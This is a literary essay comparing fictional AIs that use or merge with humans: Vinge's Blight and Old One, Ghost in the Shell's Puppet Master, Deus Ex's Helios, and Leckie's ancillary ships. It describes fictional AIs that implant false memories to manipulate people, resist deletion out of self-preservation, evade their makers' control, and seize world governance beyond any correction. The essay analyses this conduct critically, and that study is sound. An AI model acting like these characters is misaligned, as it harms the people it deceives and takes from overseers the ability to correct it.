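Pham sets off the Countermeasure, which pushes the Slow Zone outwards by thousands of light years, over the Blight and thousands of civilisations that can't live without the technology of the Beyond. Trillions of people die, and the effort kills Pham too. Shortly before his death, something gives way in his mind, and he knows that his memories of Canberra, the trading voyages and a girl named Cindi are real. SuperSummary's account of his character calls his past a fabrication, but this scene contradicts that, as the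 guide's commentary on the scene acknowledges.

Even if Pham's memories are real, they may be damaged. Vinge's prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), features a younger Pham, and Peterson (1999) complained in *Deepness in the Sky comments* that he was a different man. In the first book, Pham says he is 67 and calls himself the "yo-yo of the Fleet", who kept making fortunes and losing them. In the prequel, he is already several hundred years old and a legendary leader. Another reader, Lydia Nickerson, replied that people's accounts of their own lives often contradict one another, and that the Pham of the first book has also lost part of his memory. Vinge may simply have wanted a grander hero for the second book, but Nickerson's reading fits a man whom somebody else has put back together, who could be right that his past happened but wrong about many of its details.

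### Whether Old One is any different from the Blight

Neither Power asks permission, and both use people to reach places where Powers can't go. While alive, Old One harms far fewer people than the Blight does. The plan it leaves behind kills trillions, though the Blight would presumably have taken those people anyway.

Pham also keeps much more of himself than the Blight's victims do. He quarrels, grieves and grows close to Ravna. But that may have been useful to Old One, because it was about to die and an agent working alone, far from any Power, would need some judgement of his own.

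The best evidence that Old One valued Pham for his own sake comes when Pham learns that his memories are real. He has already done what Old One needed, so the knowledge is of use only to him. If Old One meant it as a gift, it cared about him at least a little. Vinge leaves this open, calling it "the final failing of Old One's control, or His final gift". The evidence that Old One treated Pham better is therefore stronger than the evidence that it thought of him differently.

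### Vinge's 1993 essay

A year after the novel, Vinge turned to the real world in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it could happen. A computer might "wake up", or a large network might do so along with its users. People might also become superhuman through very close links with computers or through biology.

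Vinge used the term Intelligence Amplification for using computers and networks to extend human minds. He thought this might be much easier than pure AI, because humans have already solved the hardest problems of development. But he expected a fast link to the brain to be difficult. A connection carrying 100 bits a second would help stroke victims. The optic nerve might carry about a million, but only through a huge web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new channel alongside the existing senses would be harder still, and might mean installing it while the brain was growing. Pham's godshatter arrives all at once in an unprepared adult brain, so it's not surprising that it nearly kills him.

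Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer path, but decided he couldn't promise that. People evolved to treat competition as deadly, so he thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one that started as a human. Putting a person inside the system doesn't make it safe if the person is as suspicious as Pham.

The essay also describes something like the Blight's puppets. Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening outcome. A superintelligence might still use minds of roughly human ability as components of itself. Some would only process signals, while others would be recognisably human but with a "dedication" that would put them in a mental hospital today. He didn't expect them to be flesh and blood, though in the novel they have to be because of the Zones.

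Vinge looked for hope in a rule he attributed to the mathematician I. J. Good, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He liked the rule but found it hard to say what the stronger party would gain by following it. In the novel, the Blight is a superior of a sort to Old One, and it destroys Old One.

In another passage, Vinge predicted that advanced minds would copy and merge pieces of themselves, and suggested that they might tell self from other by how much information passes between them. By that standard, Pham and his godshatter could count as a single self. Blueshell's question about who is the thrall of whom would then matter much less, though Pham never gets far enough to take comfort in this.

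### A conventional villain

The Blight is ancient and highly intelligent, but it behaves much like other invaders in science fiction. It spreads propaganda, plants agents and sends out fleets, a strategy mostly shared by Heinlein's slugs. In *All right, one quest, but never another*, Walton (2011) enjoys the novel as an epic of good against evil that opens like a story about a mummy's tomb and ends in a transcendent victory.

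The objection also has a philosophical side. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Vinge, Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) considers whether people could understand such minds at all. Hal Finney began with the popular comparison of humans to insects, which implies that trying is hopeless. If so, a Power that wants territory is suspiciously easy to understand. Vinge wrote in his working notes that when a Power makes sense to people, it is because the Power has created that appearance. This protects the novel from the objection, but it leaves readers no way to distinguish an unfathomable being that looks like a conqueror from an ordinary conqueror.

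Vinge told Gizmodo that the Blight is "not a high performance superbeing" but a "bottom feeder", one of the few Powers that try to make a living at the edge of the Transcend. Other Powers are more varied, and some are like plants. People in the Beyond mostly hear from the rare Powers that take an interest in them, and that interest is often predatory. The Blight's motives therefore reveal little about what most superintelligences would want.

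When the humans ask another Power for help, it declines. Vinge compared its position to that of a homeowner whose neighbour is poisoning the plants. The homeowner could intervene, but the neighbour has told him to go away, and he isn't willing to get into a shooting match over it.

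## Ghost in the Shell: a merger proposed as reproduction

Vinge's two rival Powers use humans without asking permission, but the AI in *Ghost in the Shell*, Mamoru Oshii's 1995 animated film, asks first. It wants to merge with Major Motoko Kusanagi, a member of a secret police squad, and argues that merging would be a way of having children. Oshii adapted the story from a manga, or Japanese comic, that Masamune Shirow began publishing in 1989.

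### Ghosts, shells and a missing daughter

In the film's Japan of 2029, people can replace part or nearly all of their bodies with machinery. Scraps from the Loft's *Ghost in the Shell (1995)* describes a "cyberbrain" as a mechanical casing that connects a human brain to computer networks. The "ghost" is the conscious self, and the "shell" is the body it lives in. Kusanagi's shell is entirely artificial and belongs to her employer, Section 9. If she resigned, she would have to return it, along with the enhanced parts of her brain. She sometimes suspects that she died long ago, or that there never was a real Kusanagi, and she points out to her partner Batou that nobody has seen their own brain.

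Intruders can enter a person's mind through the same connection that lets the ghost out onto the network. EBSCO's *Ghost in the Shell* describes hackers who take over a person's mind, and through it the body, and can make their victims commit crimes or kill themselves. Section 9 is hunting a hacker known as the Puppet Master, whose methods can be less direct.

A rubbish collector believes that his wife is divorcing him and keeping him from his little girl. A sympathetic stranger in a bar has shown him how to hack into her mind using phones along his collection round, but he is really helping the Puppet Master attack government officials. After his arrest, an officer tells him he has lived alone in a bachelor flat for ten years and has never had a wife or child. The police show him the photograph in which he remembers his daughter smiling like an angel, and ask him who he sees. He asks whether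 he will get his old memories back. They tell him he won't get all of them, and some of the false ones may stay.

The Puppet Master gives this man a false memory of a daughter he misses, and he decides for himself what to do. It doesn't have to move his hands, as Miss Penclosa moved Gilroy's. Anyone in his position might act as he does, so it is hard for him to notice that somebody else is using him.

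### A spy program asks for asylum

One night a factory that makes artificial bodies assembles one that nobody ordered. It runs away and a truck hits it. Section 9 finds no human brain cells in its head, but it does find signs of a ghost. Nakamura, who runs the Foreign Ministry's Section 6, comes to collect it and says his people lured an American hacker's mind into it and killed his original body. The artificial body then switches itself on and says they will find no corpse, because it never had a body before. It calls itself a living, thinking entity and demands political asylum.

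The officials object that the Puppet Master is only a program with an instinct for self-preservation. It replies that one could say the same of DNA. When they ask for proof that it is alive, it asks how they could prove that they are. The first reply is better, because even if people can't prove that they are alive, it doesn't follow that the Puppet Master is.

Section 6 built the Puppet Master, under the name Project 2501, for espionage and for planting programs in people's ghosts. It became aware of itself while travelling through the networks. Its programmers took this for a fault and tried to confine it, though one of them, Daita, admits in the opening scene that they aren't sure it is a fault. The Puppet Master insists that it is not an AI, by which it seems to mean that it is more than a tool. It is doubtful whether it counts as a superintelligence. It is the most gifted hacker anyone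 has met, but it took refuge in the body because it couldn't get past Section 6's defences.

Section 6 steals the body back. Kusanagi follows it to an abandoned building and, without waiting for help, attacks the tank guarding it, because she thinks she will never have another chance to look inside the Puppet Master's mind. She tears her own arms off trying to open the tank. Batou arrives, destroys the tank, and connects what is left of her to the Puppet Master.

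### The case for offspring

The Puppet Master tells Kusanagi that it is incomplete because it lacks two basic processes of life, reproduction and death. When she objects that it can copy itself, it answers that identical copies have no variety, so a single virus might destroy them all. Living things avoid this weakness by changing from one generation to the next. Individuals die, their memories die with them, and only the genes go on. The Puppet Master therefore wants to merge with her into a new, unique being, which will release varied offspring into the network and one day die.

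Humans in this world have the opposite problem, because they can have children but can't copy themselves safely. Cormack's *Ghost in the Shell*, a review of an episode of the 2026 television version, describes a company that copies children's ghosts into robots. The copies are imperfect, and the process destroys the children's brains.

Kusanagi already accepts part of the Puppet Master's reasoning. Earlier in the film, her colleague Togusa asks why she recruited him, an ordinary policeman with a family and an almost entirely human body. She tells him that a team whose members all react alike is predictable, and that overspecialising is "slow death".

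The danger is real. Commercial bananas are clones, and by the 1960s a fungus had forced the trade to give up the variety that most of the world ate. But software can become varied in other ways. The Puppet Master could make random changes to its copies, see which survived an attack, and let those exchange parts. Programmers have bred simpler programs this way for decades. Copies may also diverge on their own. Matthews discusses Dennis Taylor's Bobiverse novels, in which a man's mind runs a space probe and copies itself into others. The copies develop different personalities, don't always get on, and each claim to be the original.

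A defender of the Puppet Master could answer that altered copies would still share any flaws it hadn't noticed in itself. Kusanagi's mind has a different origin, so it might not have the same flaws. This is a good reason to want a partner, but an AI built by somebody else might do just as well as a human. The Puppet Master also doesn't explain how the offspring of a single merged being would differ from one another. If they didn't, the virus would be as dangerous as before.

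It is harder to see why the Puppet Master should want offspring at all. Animals that cared for their young left more descendants, who tended to inherit the inclination, but the Puppet Master has no such evolutionary history. Nor would variety do much for its own survival. Variety protects a lineage but often harms the individuals in it, and the Puppet Master is proposing to stop existing as an individual. The plan makes little sense if its final goal is to stay alive, and more if its final goal is to be a living thing and it lacks only reproduction and death. That goal would suit a mind whose makers have just dismissed it as a faulty program, but it is a very human one.

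### What Kusanagi agrees to

Kusanagi asks what will happen to her and says the Puppet Master seems to be getting the better deal. The Puppet Master suggests that she would understand if she knew all its capabilities, which the merger would give her. She asks for a guarantee that she can still be herself. It replies that there isn't one and asks why she would want one, telling her, "Your effort to remain what you are is what limits you."

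The answer is at least honest. But the Puppet Master had told her moments earlier that neither of them had anything to lose, and it can't promise that without also promising that she will still be there. Its other point, that everything changes, is true but doesn't settle much. People change over years, usually while remembering who they were and caring about some of the same things. Kusanagi's change would happen all at once, and she couldn't reverse it if she disliked the result.

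Kusanagi agrees to the merger, according to the plot summary in Scraps from the Loft. This distinguishes her from the victims of possession in earlier stories, and from Susan in *Demon Seed*, whose captor created the conditions in which she agreed. Kusanagi had been unhappy with her life for some time, and she went looking for the Puppet Master against her partner's advice. The Puppet Master didn't wreck her body. But when she decides, she is lying in pieces in a flooded building, and Section 6's snipers are aiming at both of them. Batou had promised to disconnect her if she went in too far, but he loses the sound and can't hear the proposal.

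The rubbish collector's case is another reason to doubt Kusanagi's consent. He believed he was acting freely, and the Puppet Master is now connected directly to her brain. It also tells her that it has known about her for a long time. Earlier, on a boat with Batou, she had heard a voice recite a line from the Bible about seeing a dim image in a mirror, apparently the Puppet Master's first approach. If it were willing to alter her wishes, it would hardly need her permission, and nothing in the film shows that it did alter them, but neither she nor the audience could tell if it had.

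The merger solves a problem with the bargains in *Count Zero*, where the loa can abandon a human they no longer need. The Puppet Master can't abandon Kusanagi once they are the same being. But if the Puppet Master misled her, she will no longer exist separately to object.

### Who wakes up

The snipers destroy the Puppet Master's body, but Batou shields Kusanagi's head. The person who wakes in his safe house, in a child-sized shell he has found, tells him she is neither the Major nor the Puppet Master but a combination of both. She promises that they will meet again. Her closing words, as quoted in Movie Mistakes' *Ghost in the Shell*, are "Where does the newborn go? The net is vast and infinite".

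The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that people could be sure of surviving a merger with AI, and several stories show why asking the survivor might not settle the question. In Greg Egan's "Learning to Be Me", a small computer learns to imitate its owner's brain and eventually replaces it. Matthews notes that the narrator is full of doubt before the switch and content afterwards, though he no longer knows exactly what it felt like to be his former self. A good imitation would also be content, so his contentment is weak evidence that he survived. In Rachel Swirsky's "Grand Jeté", a dying girl named Mara meets a robot with a copy of her mind. Mara thinks of the robot as a false daughter, but the robot is sure that it is Mara, or used to be.

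Oshii's newborn has no original that could dispute its account of itself. It also claims less than these copies do, since it says it isn't Kusanagi. This denial may be more believable than a claim to be her, because the newborn gains nothing obvious from it. But it knows Batou and speaks to him as a friend. Kusanagi and the Puppet Master have both partly survived if survival is a matter of degree. If it is all or nothing, both died, and the newborn is a third person with their memories.

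### Freedom for whom

Many viewers see the ending as a liberation. High on Films calls the merger a synthesis rather than a takeover, and argues that Kusanagi accepts because staying the same would be another form of death. The film gives this reading some support. Kusanagi tells Batou that she feels confined. She goes diving even though her body could sink, and as she floats back up she imagines becoming someone else. At the end she walks out of the house with nobody giving her orders.

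But it is strange to call Kusanagi's choice an escape if remaining unchanged is one form of death and merging might be another. Palmer worried that the gods in Philip K. Dick's fiction would absorb people into a unity without differences, and the Puppet Master comes close to offering such a unity. It argues for variety, but then urges her to rise to a higher plane and tells her, in a speech that Movie Mistakes quotes, "It is time to become a part of all things." It also expects her to bear their offspring, as Proteus expected of Susan, though Kusanagi's will live on the network.

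The literary scholar Katherine Hayles objects more generally to treating the self as information that could do without a body. In Matthews's summary, she argues that information always needs a physical medium and that visions of the posthuman tend to leave out the flesh. This is a fair criticism of the Puppet Master's talk of higher planes, but it applies less to its plan, which requires a brain that can die. The being born from the merger also can't go anywhere until Batou finds it a body.

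### The manga and the 2026 series

Shirow's manga is much less solemn than Oshii's version. In *The Ghost in the Shell*, a review of the 2026 series' first episodes, Cormack describes the manga as full of silly humour and exaggerated faces, while Oshii's characters ponder their existence with blank faces. The series, by the studio Science Saru, ran for ten episodes from July to September 2026 and covers the whole manga. In *Science Saru's The Ghost In The Shell Exceeded Our Expectations*, a conversation published by Colbert (2026), the critic Chris Person is struck by how loyal the series is to Shirow, and calls Oshii's interpretation "transcendental, almost Catholic".

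The series gives the Puppet Master a new backstory. According to Moe Sucks' *The Ghost in the Shell Ep. 8* (2026), its ability to learn surprises its creators, and Nakamura orders them to delete its personality. By then it has developed a desperate need to preserve itself. Its wish to survive therefore comes before its wish for children, and its later argument follows from this more closely than in the film. In the last episode, which Moe Sucks' *The Ghost in the Shell Ep. 10* (2026) quotes, it compares itself to cells that multiply for ever and people who never die. It thinks that both would end in paralysis, and that it has no resilience against collapse because its system does not allow for ageing or evolution. Even so, the Puppet Master itself would not survive a merger, though something of it would.

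The merger also comes later than in Oshii's film. The Puppet Master's artificial body is already beyond repair, and Kusanagi believes the Puppet Master no longer exists. She is a fugitive after a public scandal over her killing of a suspect, and has faked her death by letting a sniper shoot a body she was controlling remotely. Only her brain is left, in a crude battery-powered case. Mould has ruined her spare body, so Batou goes to take one from a gang of scavengers, joking that this makes him a murderer.

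While he is away, a voice reaches her. In the dialogue reported in *ネットは広大だわ* (hidegomi, 2026), she recognises the Puppet Master, but says that it should have ceased to exist and asks whether her memory is confused. It replies that it is the wrong one to ask, which is reasonable because it has altered other people's memories. She is in less immediate danger than in the film, but she is even more alone and has no body. She admits that she can't fully trust it, then accepts.

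Moe Sucks considers the merger a liberation for Kusanagi, both from the state, which made her body and would never have let her go, and from a cyborg existence in which she couldn't reproduce. The being that wakes up has a male, rather androgynous body. Moe Sucks describes it as more like a child of the two than like her, but recognises her personality in the silly faces it pulls to try out its new features. Batou thinks he has simply moved her into another shell, while the official records list her as dead.

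## Deus Ex: an AI that seeks human understanding in order to govern

In *Deus Ex*, a video game that the studio Ion Storm released in 2000, an AI called Helios proposes a merger so that it can run the world, whereas the Puppet Master proposes one so that it can have offspring. Helios asks JC Denton, the player's character, so the player has to answer.

### Three plans for the world

In the game's 2050s, a plague called the Gray Death is killing people everywhere, and hardly anyone but the rich and powerful can get the vaccine. Denton works for a United Nations anti-terrorist force, and microscopic machines in his body give him superhuman abilities. He discovers that the billionaire Bob Page created the plague and controls the vaccine. Page leads Majestic 12, a conspiracy that broke away from the Illuminati, the elite that used to rule in secret. Page plans to merge with Helios and become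 dictator of the world.

Denton goes after Page at Area 51, the Nevada base through which all electronic communications pass. PC Gamer's *The Deus Ex decision* describes what the others want from Denton. Morgan Everett, one of the Illuminati, wants him to kill Page and keep the machinery, so that the two of them can run what Everett calls a "compassionate conspiracy". Tracer Tong, a scientist, wants him to blow up the base, which would also destroy global communications. Tong argues that somebody will always seize a technology with global reach, and he prefers city-states small enough for their citizens to understand. Helios, the AI, wants to merge with Denton.

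### Where Helios came from

Majestic 12 used Daedalus, an AI that Everett had designed, to spy on the world's messages. Daedalus was supposed to identify terrorist groups, and it eventually identified Majestic 12 as one. Everett calls this a pattern-matching error, though Majestic 12 was spreading a plague at the time. According to the fan-run Deus Ex Wiki, Majestic 12 could not override Daedalus. The AI helped Denton escape from a Majestic 12 prison cell and spoke to him through a communications implant in his head.

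Page sent Icarus, a version of Daedalus modified to be easier to control, to drive Daedalus off the network. Everett upgraded Daedalus to fight back, and Denton helped connect it to the US military networks. Instead, the two AIs merged into Helios. Page had been listening in and had planned for the merger. In an in-game email reproduced on the fan site Nuwen's *Deus Ex*, a technician reports that Page wants to be connected to Helios immediately after the final tests. The technician doubts that this is a good idea but leaves the decision to the doctors.

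Helios has a preference of its own. It tells Denton that he is ready and that it does not wish to wait for Page. GameBanshee's walkthrough *Merge with Helios AI Ending* shows that it also gives Denton a login in Page's name, with the password "uberalles", so he can reach the routers.

When Helios makes its offer to Denton, the only reason it gives for turning Page down is the wait. Page's engineers are still testing, while Denton is standing in front of it. Helios's origins could suggest that it also rejects Page because he is wicked, since it was formed partly from Daedalus, which had classed Page's organisation as terrorists. But it was also formed from Icarus, which worked for Page.

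### Helios's case

At their first meeting, Helios gives Denton orders, and he calls it just a machine. The essay *The Same Wound, Two Outcomes* paraphrases Helios's reply that people invented democracy's checks and balances because they realised they were unfit to govern themselves. Helios claims to be a more advanced system for the same purpose, without the unpredictable people. Denton replies that democratic competition is worth having even when it is messy. He says he will think about it, and leaves.

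When Denton comes back, Helios is less imperious. It describes itself as isolated, pure and stagnant, then makes its offer: "With human understanding and network access, we can administrate the world". Denton asks what will happen to him, and Helios answers, "You will be who you will be. We are our choices."

Helios's ability to administer the world is the easiest part to believe. It can hear everything anyone transmits, and PC Gamer notes that it has already ordered the Hong Kong police to clear the roadblocks and outlaw the triads. One of those triads, the Luminous Path, has been sheltering Tong and helping Denton. Helios can issue orders, but it either doesn't know or doesn't care who has been fighting on Denton's side, and perhaps it needs a human for this sort of understanding.

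Someone can understand people without caring about them. Page understands people very well. In the opening scene, he describes offering a senator with the plague a place on the vaccine list, and is amused at how willing the man became. The Goa'uld in *Stargate* also understand people very well, and they torture their hosts anyway. If Helios gained only understanding, it might just become better at predicting what people would put up with.

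Players who defend the merger usually think Denton would contribute more than that. Tom Francis, who chose it in PC Gamer's staff debate, argued that Helios is sentient enough to want something but doesn't know what, so it needs a person to tell good from bad. *The Same Wound, Two Outcomes* also describes Helios as lacking the capacity to want the right things. On this reading, the human supplies the final goals and the AI is the means to them, which reverses the arrangement in most of these stories. But Helios already seems to have the goal of governing, and it has started to do so. PC Gamer also lists as a drawback that nobody knows how much control Helios would give Denton.

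One man may also be unable to supply what Helios lacks. Denton is a strange choice of representative, because Majestic 12 engineered him as a weapon. The game gives conflicting evidence about his past, but Nuwen concludes from records in a cloning lab that he is probably no more than three years old, with false memories and an artificially accelerated childhood. A merger might show Helios what it is like to be Denton, which it couldn't learn by reading messages. But asking people would be a better way to find out what everyone else wants, and Helios is already connected to every communications device on the planet.

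### Who could correct it

Francis thought a dictator could go wrong only through stupidity or evil. The merger looked safe to him because Helios was neither stupid nor evil. Francis overlooked rulers who are clever and mean well but are mistaken about what is good for people. Nobody could make Helios act on a complaint, even though it would hear every one.

Helios's argument about democracy also weakens its own case for ruling. If people invented checks because they couldn't trust anyone with unlimited power, that is a reason to check any ruler who might make mistakes, including an AI. Daedalus, which nobody could override, had already reinterpreted its instructions and turned on its owners. This helped Denton only because the new interpretation happened to favor him.

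*The Same Wound, Two Outcomes* sees Denton himself as the check on Helios. He argues and walks away, and Helios waits instead of forcing him, which the essay takes as a sign that Helios knows it needs someone like him. It does need him, but he can walk away only until they merge, when Helios's main critic becomes part of Helios.

### The player's answer

Unlike viewers of *Ghost in the Shell*, who watch Kusanagi agree, players of *Deus Ex* make the decision for Denton, after many hours of making his other choices. The University of Warwick web essay *Shoot, Strafe, Soliloquy* describes how the game responds to those choices, with Denton's brother Paul praising him if he spares his enemies and calling him a murderer if he kills everyone. By the end, a player may feel entitled to say, as Francis did, that the human half of the new ruler can be trusted.

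If Helios wants moral judgement, it is careless about whose it gets, because it merges with Denton without checking how he has behaved. According to the wiki's list of endings, Denton has to release the uplink locks, start the main router and go through with the merger. A Denton who has shot people across three continents can do this as easily as a merciful one.

The player also risks much less than Denton does. The game ends with the merger, so the player never has to live under the new ruler or find out whether Denton's own mind survives. In the closing scene, which the player can only watch, Denton becomes an all-knowing, absolute ruler. The scene is followed by Voltaire's remark that if God did not exist, it would be necessary to invent him.

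Players disagree about whether to merge with Helios. Tony Ellis, another PC Gamer writer, chose the Illuminati because he wanted humans to control their own destiny, however badly. On a MobyGames forum in 2008, a player called worldwideweird objected that a "benevolent" dictator is still a dictator, and asked whom the benevolence was for. This player preferred Tong's ending, partly because it freed Denton from all the voices in his head. The critic who replayed the game for Rock Paper Shotgun's *Is Deus Ex Still The Best Game Ever?* had chosen Tong's dark age at 22. Fifteen years later, he merged with Helios because he thought that cutting off communications would condemn billions to misery and death. He considered a truly benevolent dictatorship impossible, but thought it would be the fairest form of government if it could exist, and because this was fantasy, he accepted that it could. That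 is a reasonable way to choose an ending, but he assumed that Helios was benevolent, which it would have to prove.

The developers say they didn't want to settle the matter. Warren Spector, who led the project, wrote in a December 2000 article reprinted by Nuwen that he wanted players to be collaborators who would make choices and deal with the consequences. For the game's 25th anniversary, he told PC Gamer in *Deus Ex devs say they weren't trying to make a statement* that his own view of the right future for humanity was "irrelevant". He had also wanted a fourth ending in which Denton sides with Page, but the team ran out of time. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Deus Ex* accepts that the final question has no right answer.

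Joshua Wolens, who reported Spector's remarks for PC Gamer, doubted that developers can keep their own politics out of a game, since they decide which choices to offer. An early design supports his view. According to the wiki's history of the game, a 1997 plan had an AI called Adam kill Page and become the main villain. Players could also have merged with the AI in that version, but the offer would have looked much less attractive because they would have been joining the enemy.

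### Invisible War: the offer to everyone

The sequel, *Deus Ex: Invisible War* (2003), is set twenty years later and treats all three endings as having happened. Denton merged with Helios, destroyed the communications network and meant to rebuild society with the Illuminati. But the merger went wrong and left him in something like a coma, so the world got no benevolent ruler. The loss of communications led to a worldwide depression called the Collapse. Corporations and a new religion then took power, and the Illuminati secretly ran both.

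The player is now Alex D, a clone of Denton whose unusual biology can repair the merger. Denton-Helios then plans to spread microscopic machines that will enhance everyone's body and mind and connect them all to Helios. In an early draft of the script, which appears in The Cutting Room Floor's *Notes:Deus Ex* and may differ from the finished game, Denton-Helios argues that governments divide power because people are ambitious and unjust, so it would be better to improve the people. It says Helios could run every branch of government and take account of everyone's opinions daily, through a terminal in each home.

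Alex says this sounds like putting everyone on antidepressants, and asks whether that is freedom. Denton asks in return whether it is freedom when one child is born poor and another is enhanced from birth. This is his best argument, because when the rich can buy intelligence, people aren't being left as nature made them either.

Denton is less convincing on privacy. When Alex asks about people who don't want anyone looking into their minds, Denton replies that on reflection they will see it is for the best. Alex points out that this doesn't answer the question. Denton then cites the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought that God has no need of general ideas because he understands each individual completely. A ruler with that knowledge could judge every case on its merits instead of applying crude rules. It would also no longer have to rely on one engineered soldier to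 guess what humanity wants. Denton has explained why Helios would find it useful to read everyone's mind, but he still hasn't told Alex whether anyone could refuse.

Denton could refuse the merger, and at first he did. When he agreed, he risked his own mind, but he had no authority to choose a ruler for the rest of the world. Alex is asked to consent to changes in the bodies and minds of ten billion other people, and must decide alone whether people should ever hand such power to an AI, a question the leaders of AI companies were still disputing in 2026. The daily votes would begin only after everyone had joined and Helios had altered the voters, so their approval, like Greenstalk's loyalty to the Blight, would mean little.

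Denton's organisation, ApostleCorp, already has a poor record on consent. In the draft, its scientists rewrite the DNA of Alex and other trainees without telling them what the treatment is for, and an earlier version of the treatment nearly kills Paul. When Alex complains, one scientist replies that security was already too lax. When asked what will happen if people resist, Denton says only that they will recognise true equality.

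Even so, PC Gamer thought this ending seemed to produce a perfect society, and read it as the developers' approval of the merger. It also read the Collapse as their verdict on Tong's plan. If so, the sequel's developers answered the question that Spector had declined to answer, though Alex also asks most of the good questions in the draft.

### Person of Interest: advice without a merger

In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011 to 2016), an AI gets a human's help without entering her mind. Harold Finch builds the Machine, a surveillance system that predicts violent crimes, and teaches it to value people's lives and choices. It speaks to Root, a hacker, first by phone and later through an implant in her ear. She passes on its words and usually does what it asks, but she controls her own body and can argue or refuse. By merging with Denton, Helios would lose a helper who could act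 in the world and still disagree with it.

The Machine's rival, Samaritan, thinks people need an AI to impose order on them. It speaks through Gabriel, a boy of about ten, and in the episode "The Cold War" it negotiates with the Machine, which speaks through Root. Samaritan doesn't have to possess Gabriel because he seems happy to help, but a child can hardly judge what he is helping with. Root can judge what she is helping with, and she chooses the work knowing that it may kill her. It does kill her in the last season, and the Machine then adopts her voice.

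## Ancillary Justice: an AI that occupies human bodies because it was built to

In Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013), an empire freezes captives from the planets it conquers and puts the AI of a warship into them. Neither the captives nor the AI had a say in this, whereas the Puppet Master and Helios each choose a human and make an offer. The AI narrates the novel, so readers almost never hear from the person whose body it is using.

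The novel and its sequels, *Ancillary Sword* (2014) and *Ancillary Mercy* (2015), follow the decline of this empire, the Radch. Its ruler, Anaander Mianaai, is one person with thousands of cloned bodies. The Radchaai call every human "she", whatever their sex, but call a ship "it" because they consider it equipment.

### How the Radch makes an ancillary

An ancillary is a human body that a ship's AI uses as its own. In Leckie's *Ancillary Sword*, the narrator, Breq, describes the procedure. The Radch prefers captives in their late teens or early adulthood, and may keep them frozen for centuries. When a ship needs a body, a medic thaws one and inserts an implant that cuts some connections in the brain and makes others. This destroys the captive's identity and puts the ship's in its place. Terror and nausea can last a week or more, even though the body now knows that it is the ship. If they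 go on too long, the crew destroys the body and takes another from storage.

Leckie told Bourke (2014), in *Sleeps With Monsters*, that she dislikes readers calling ancillaries "reanimated", because their bodies never died, or "mind-wiped", which she also considers inaccurate. Surgery removes the brain's sense of who it is and rebuilds it to perceive itself as part of the ship, while a constant signal links it to the other bodies. She pointed out to Slaughter, in *Ann Leckie Chats About Character Development, and Sufficiently Advanced Technology*, that strokes sometimes take away a person's sense of identity, so the first step isn't far-fetched, though the rest is invented. An ancillary is more than a remote body like the Blight's, because its brain can carry on being the ship when the signal fails.

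A reader asked Leckie whether the captives are still awake inside, slowly going mad. She said, in a reply published by Reactor, that it's complicated. They have the same brain and in that way are still conscious, but they no longer see themselves as the people they were. Unlike Doyle's Gilroy, who could watch his own hand and object to what it was doing, an ancillary has nobody left inside to object.

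### One mind in many bodies

The ship, *Justice of Toren*, has hundreds of bodies and sometimes thousands. Twenty of them make up a unit called One Esk, which helps to occupy the city of Ors under a young officer, Lieutenant Awn. SuperSummary's *Ancillary Justice* describes a scene in which a small girl teaches one of these bodies a song, and the bodies on patrol elsewhere start singing it. Leckie told Orbit that she didn't start the book for a long time because this experience was difficult to convey. She solved this by making the ship a nearly omniscient narrator, since it can watch several places at once and see what its officers feel.

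About twenty years later, Breq is the only body left. She finds Seivarden, an officer who once served on the ship, lying in the snow and has to feel for a pulse. She used to know a person's temperature and hormone levels without trying, and in a passage quoted by SuperSummary she calls herself "blind" without that ability.

Her sense of self had begun to split before that. "I" used to mean the whole ship, and a single unit was part of it, like a hand. In a passage reproduced in Biblioklept's *Is identity a matter of fragments held together by convenient or useful narrative?* (2016), Breq recalls that the ship once altered One Esk's memory of a massacre, and that One Esk was surprised. The surprise shows that One Esk was already becoming separate from the ship. She wonders whether One Esk's singing, which no other unit shared, had something to do with it.

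### The body that calls for help

After one of One Esk's bodies dies in Ors, the medic thaws a replacement, and Awn insists on watching. According to SuperSummary, the captive wakes in terror and pain and calls for help in a language that isn't Radchaai. One Esk feels her fear too before it gains control. Awn takes the body in her arms and tries to reassure it. The medic tells Awn that she may be in the wrong place if she's so squeamish.

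Soon after feeling the captive's terror from the inside, One Esk is annoyed by her voice. It dislikes the sound, finds that the body knows no interesting songs, and suspects the medic of choosing this body out of spite.

Helios thought that human understanding would make it fit to govern, but One Esk understands the captive as completely as anyone could and still doesn't help her. Leckie explains that a ship with twenty bodies doesn't much mind if one of them feels terrible, especially when it has been through this many times and knows the feeling will pass. Awn was trying to comfort the captive, but One Esk remembers being held, and SuperSummary suggests that Awn's kindness in this scene helps explain why One Esk is so attached to her.

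### Awn's death

Mianaai is secretly at war with herself. Some of her bodies have ended the conquests and banned the making of new ancillaries, while others want the old empire back. In Ors, one of the bodies that want it back orders a massacre in a temple, and Awn and One Esk obey. During the massacre, a jamming device cuts One Esk's bodies off from each other. One of them, alone for the first time, wonders whether it could shoot Awn if she refused to obey. SuperSummary interprets this as the body's first glimpse that it might be able to disobey.

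Later, three of Mianaai's bodies come aboard the ship. One of them enters a code that the ship thinks is invalid but finds itself responding to anyway, and then alters the ship's memories. Mianaai tells Awn to prove her loyalty by spying on a friend, Lieutenant Skaaiat. Awn refuses, and Mianaai orders an ancillary from another unit to shoot her. Elsewhere on board, One Esk becomes so agitated that the ship asks for someone to sedate it. Awn says she should have died in the temple rather than obey. The ancillary shoots her, then kills the Mianaai body that gave the order.

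Mianaai's surviving bodies jam the ship's signals and destroy the ship. One of the ship's bodies, One Esk Nineteen, escapes in a shuttle, overwhelmed by grief and guilt. It takes the name Breq and sets out to kill as many of Mianaai's bodies as it can.

The first shot shows that the ship will kill someone it loves if its ruler tells it to. The second shows that it can also kill its ruler, which makes the first harder to excuse. SuperSummary reports that the ship thought it had to obey to hide that a different Mianaai already controlled it. If so, it was calculating, not simply acting under compulsion. But Mianaai had just been editing the ship's mind, so the ship couldn't be sure the calculation was its own.

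### Why a warship has feelings

Leckie explains these emotions within the story. A human soldier makes a joke in front of an ancillary, worries that she has offended the ship, and apologises. The ancillary agrees that ships have feelings. It says, in a passage quoted in Working Library's *Ancillary Justice*, that without them trivial decisions become "excruciating attempts to compare endless arrays of inconsequential things".

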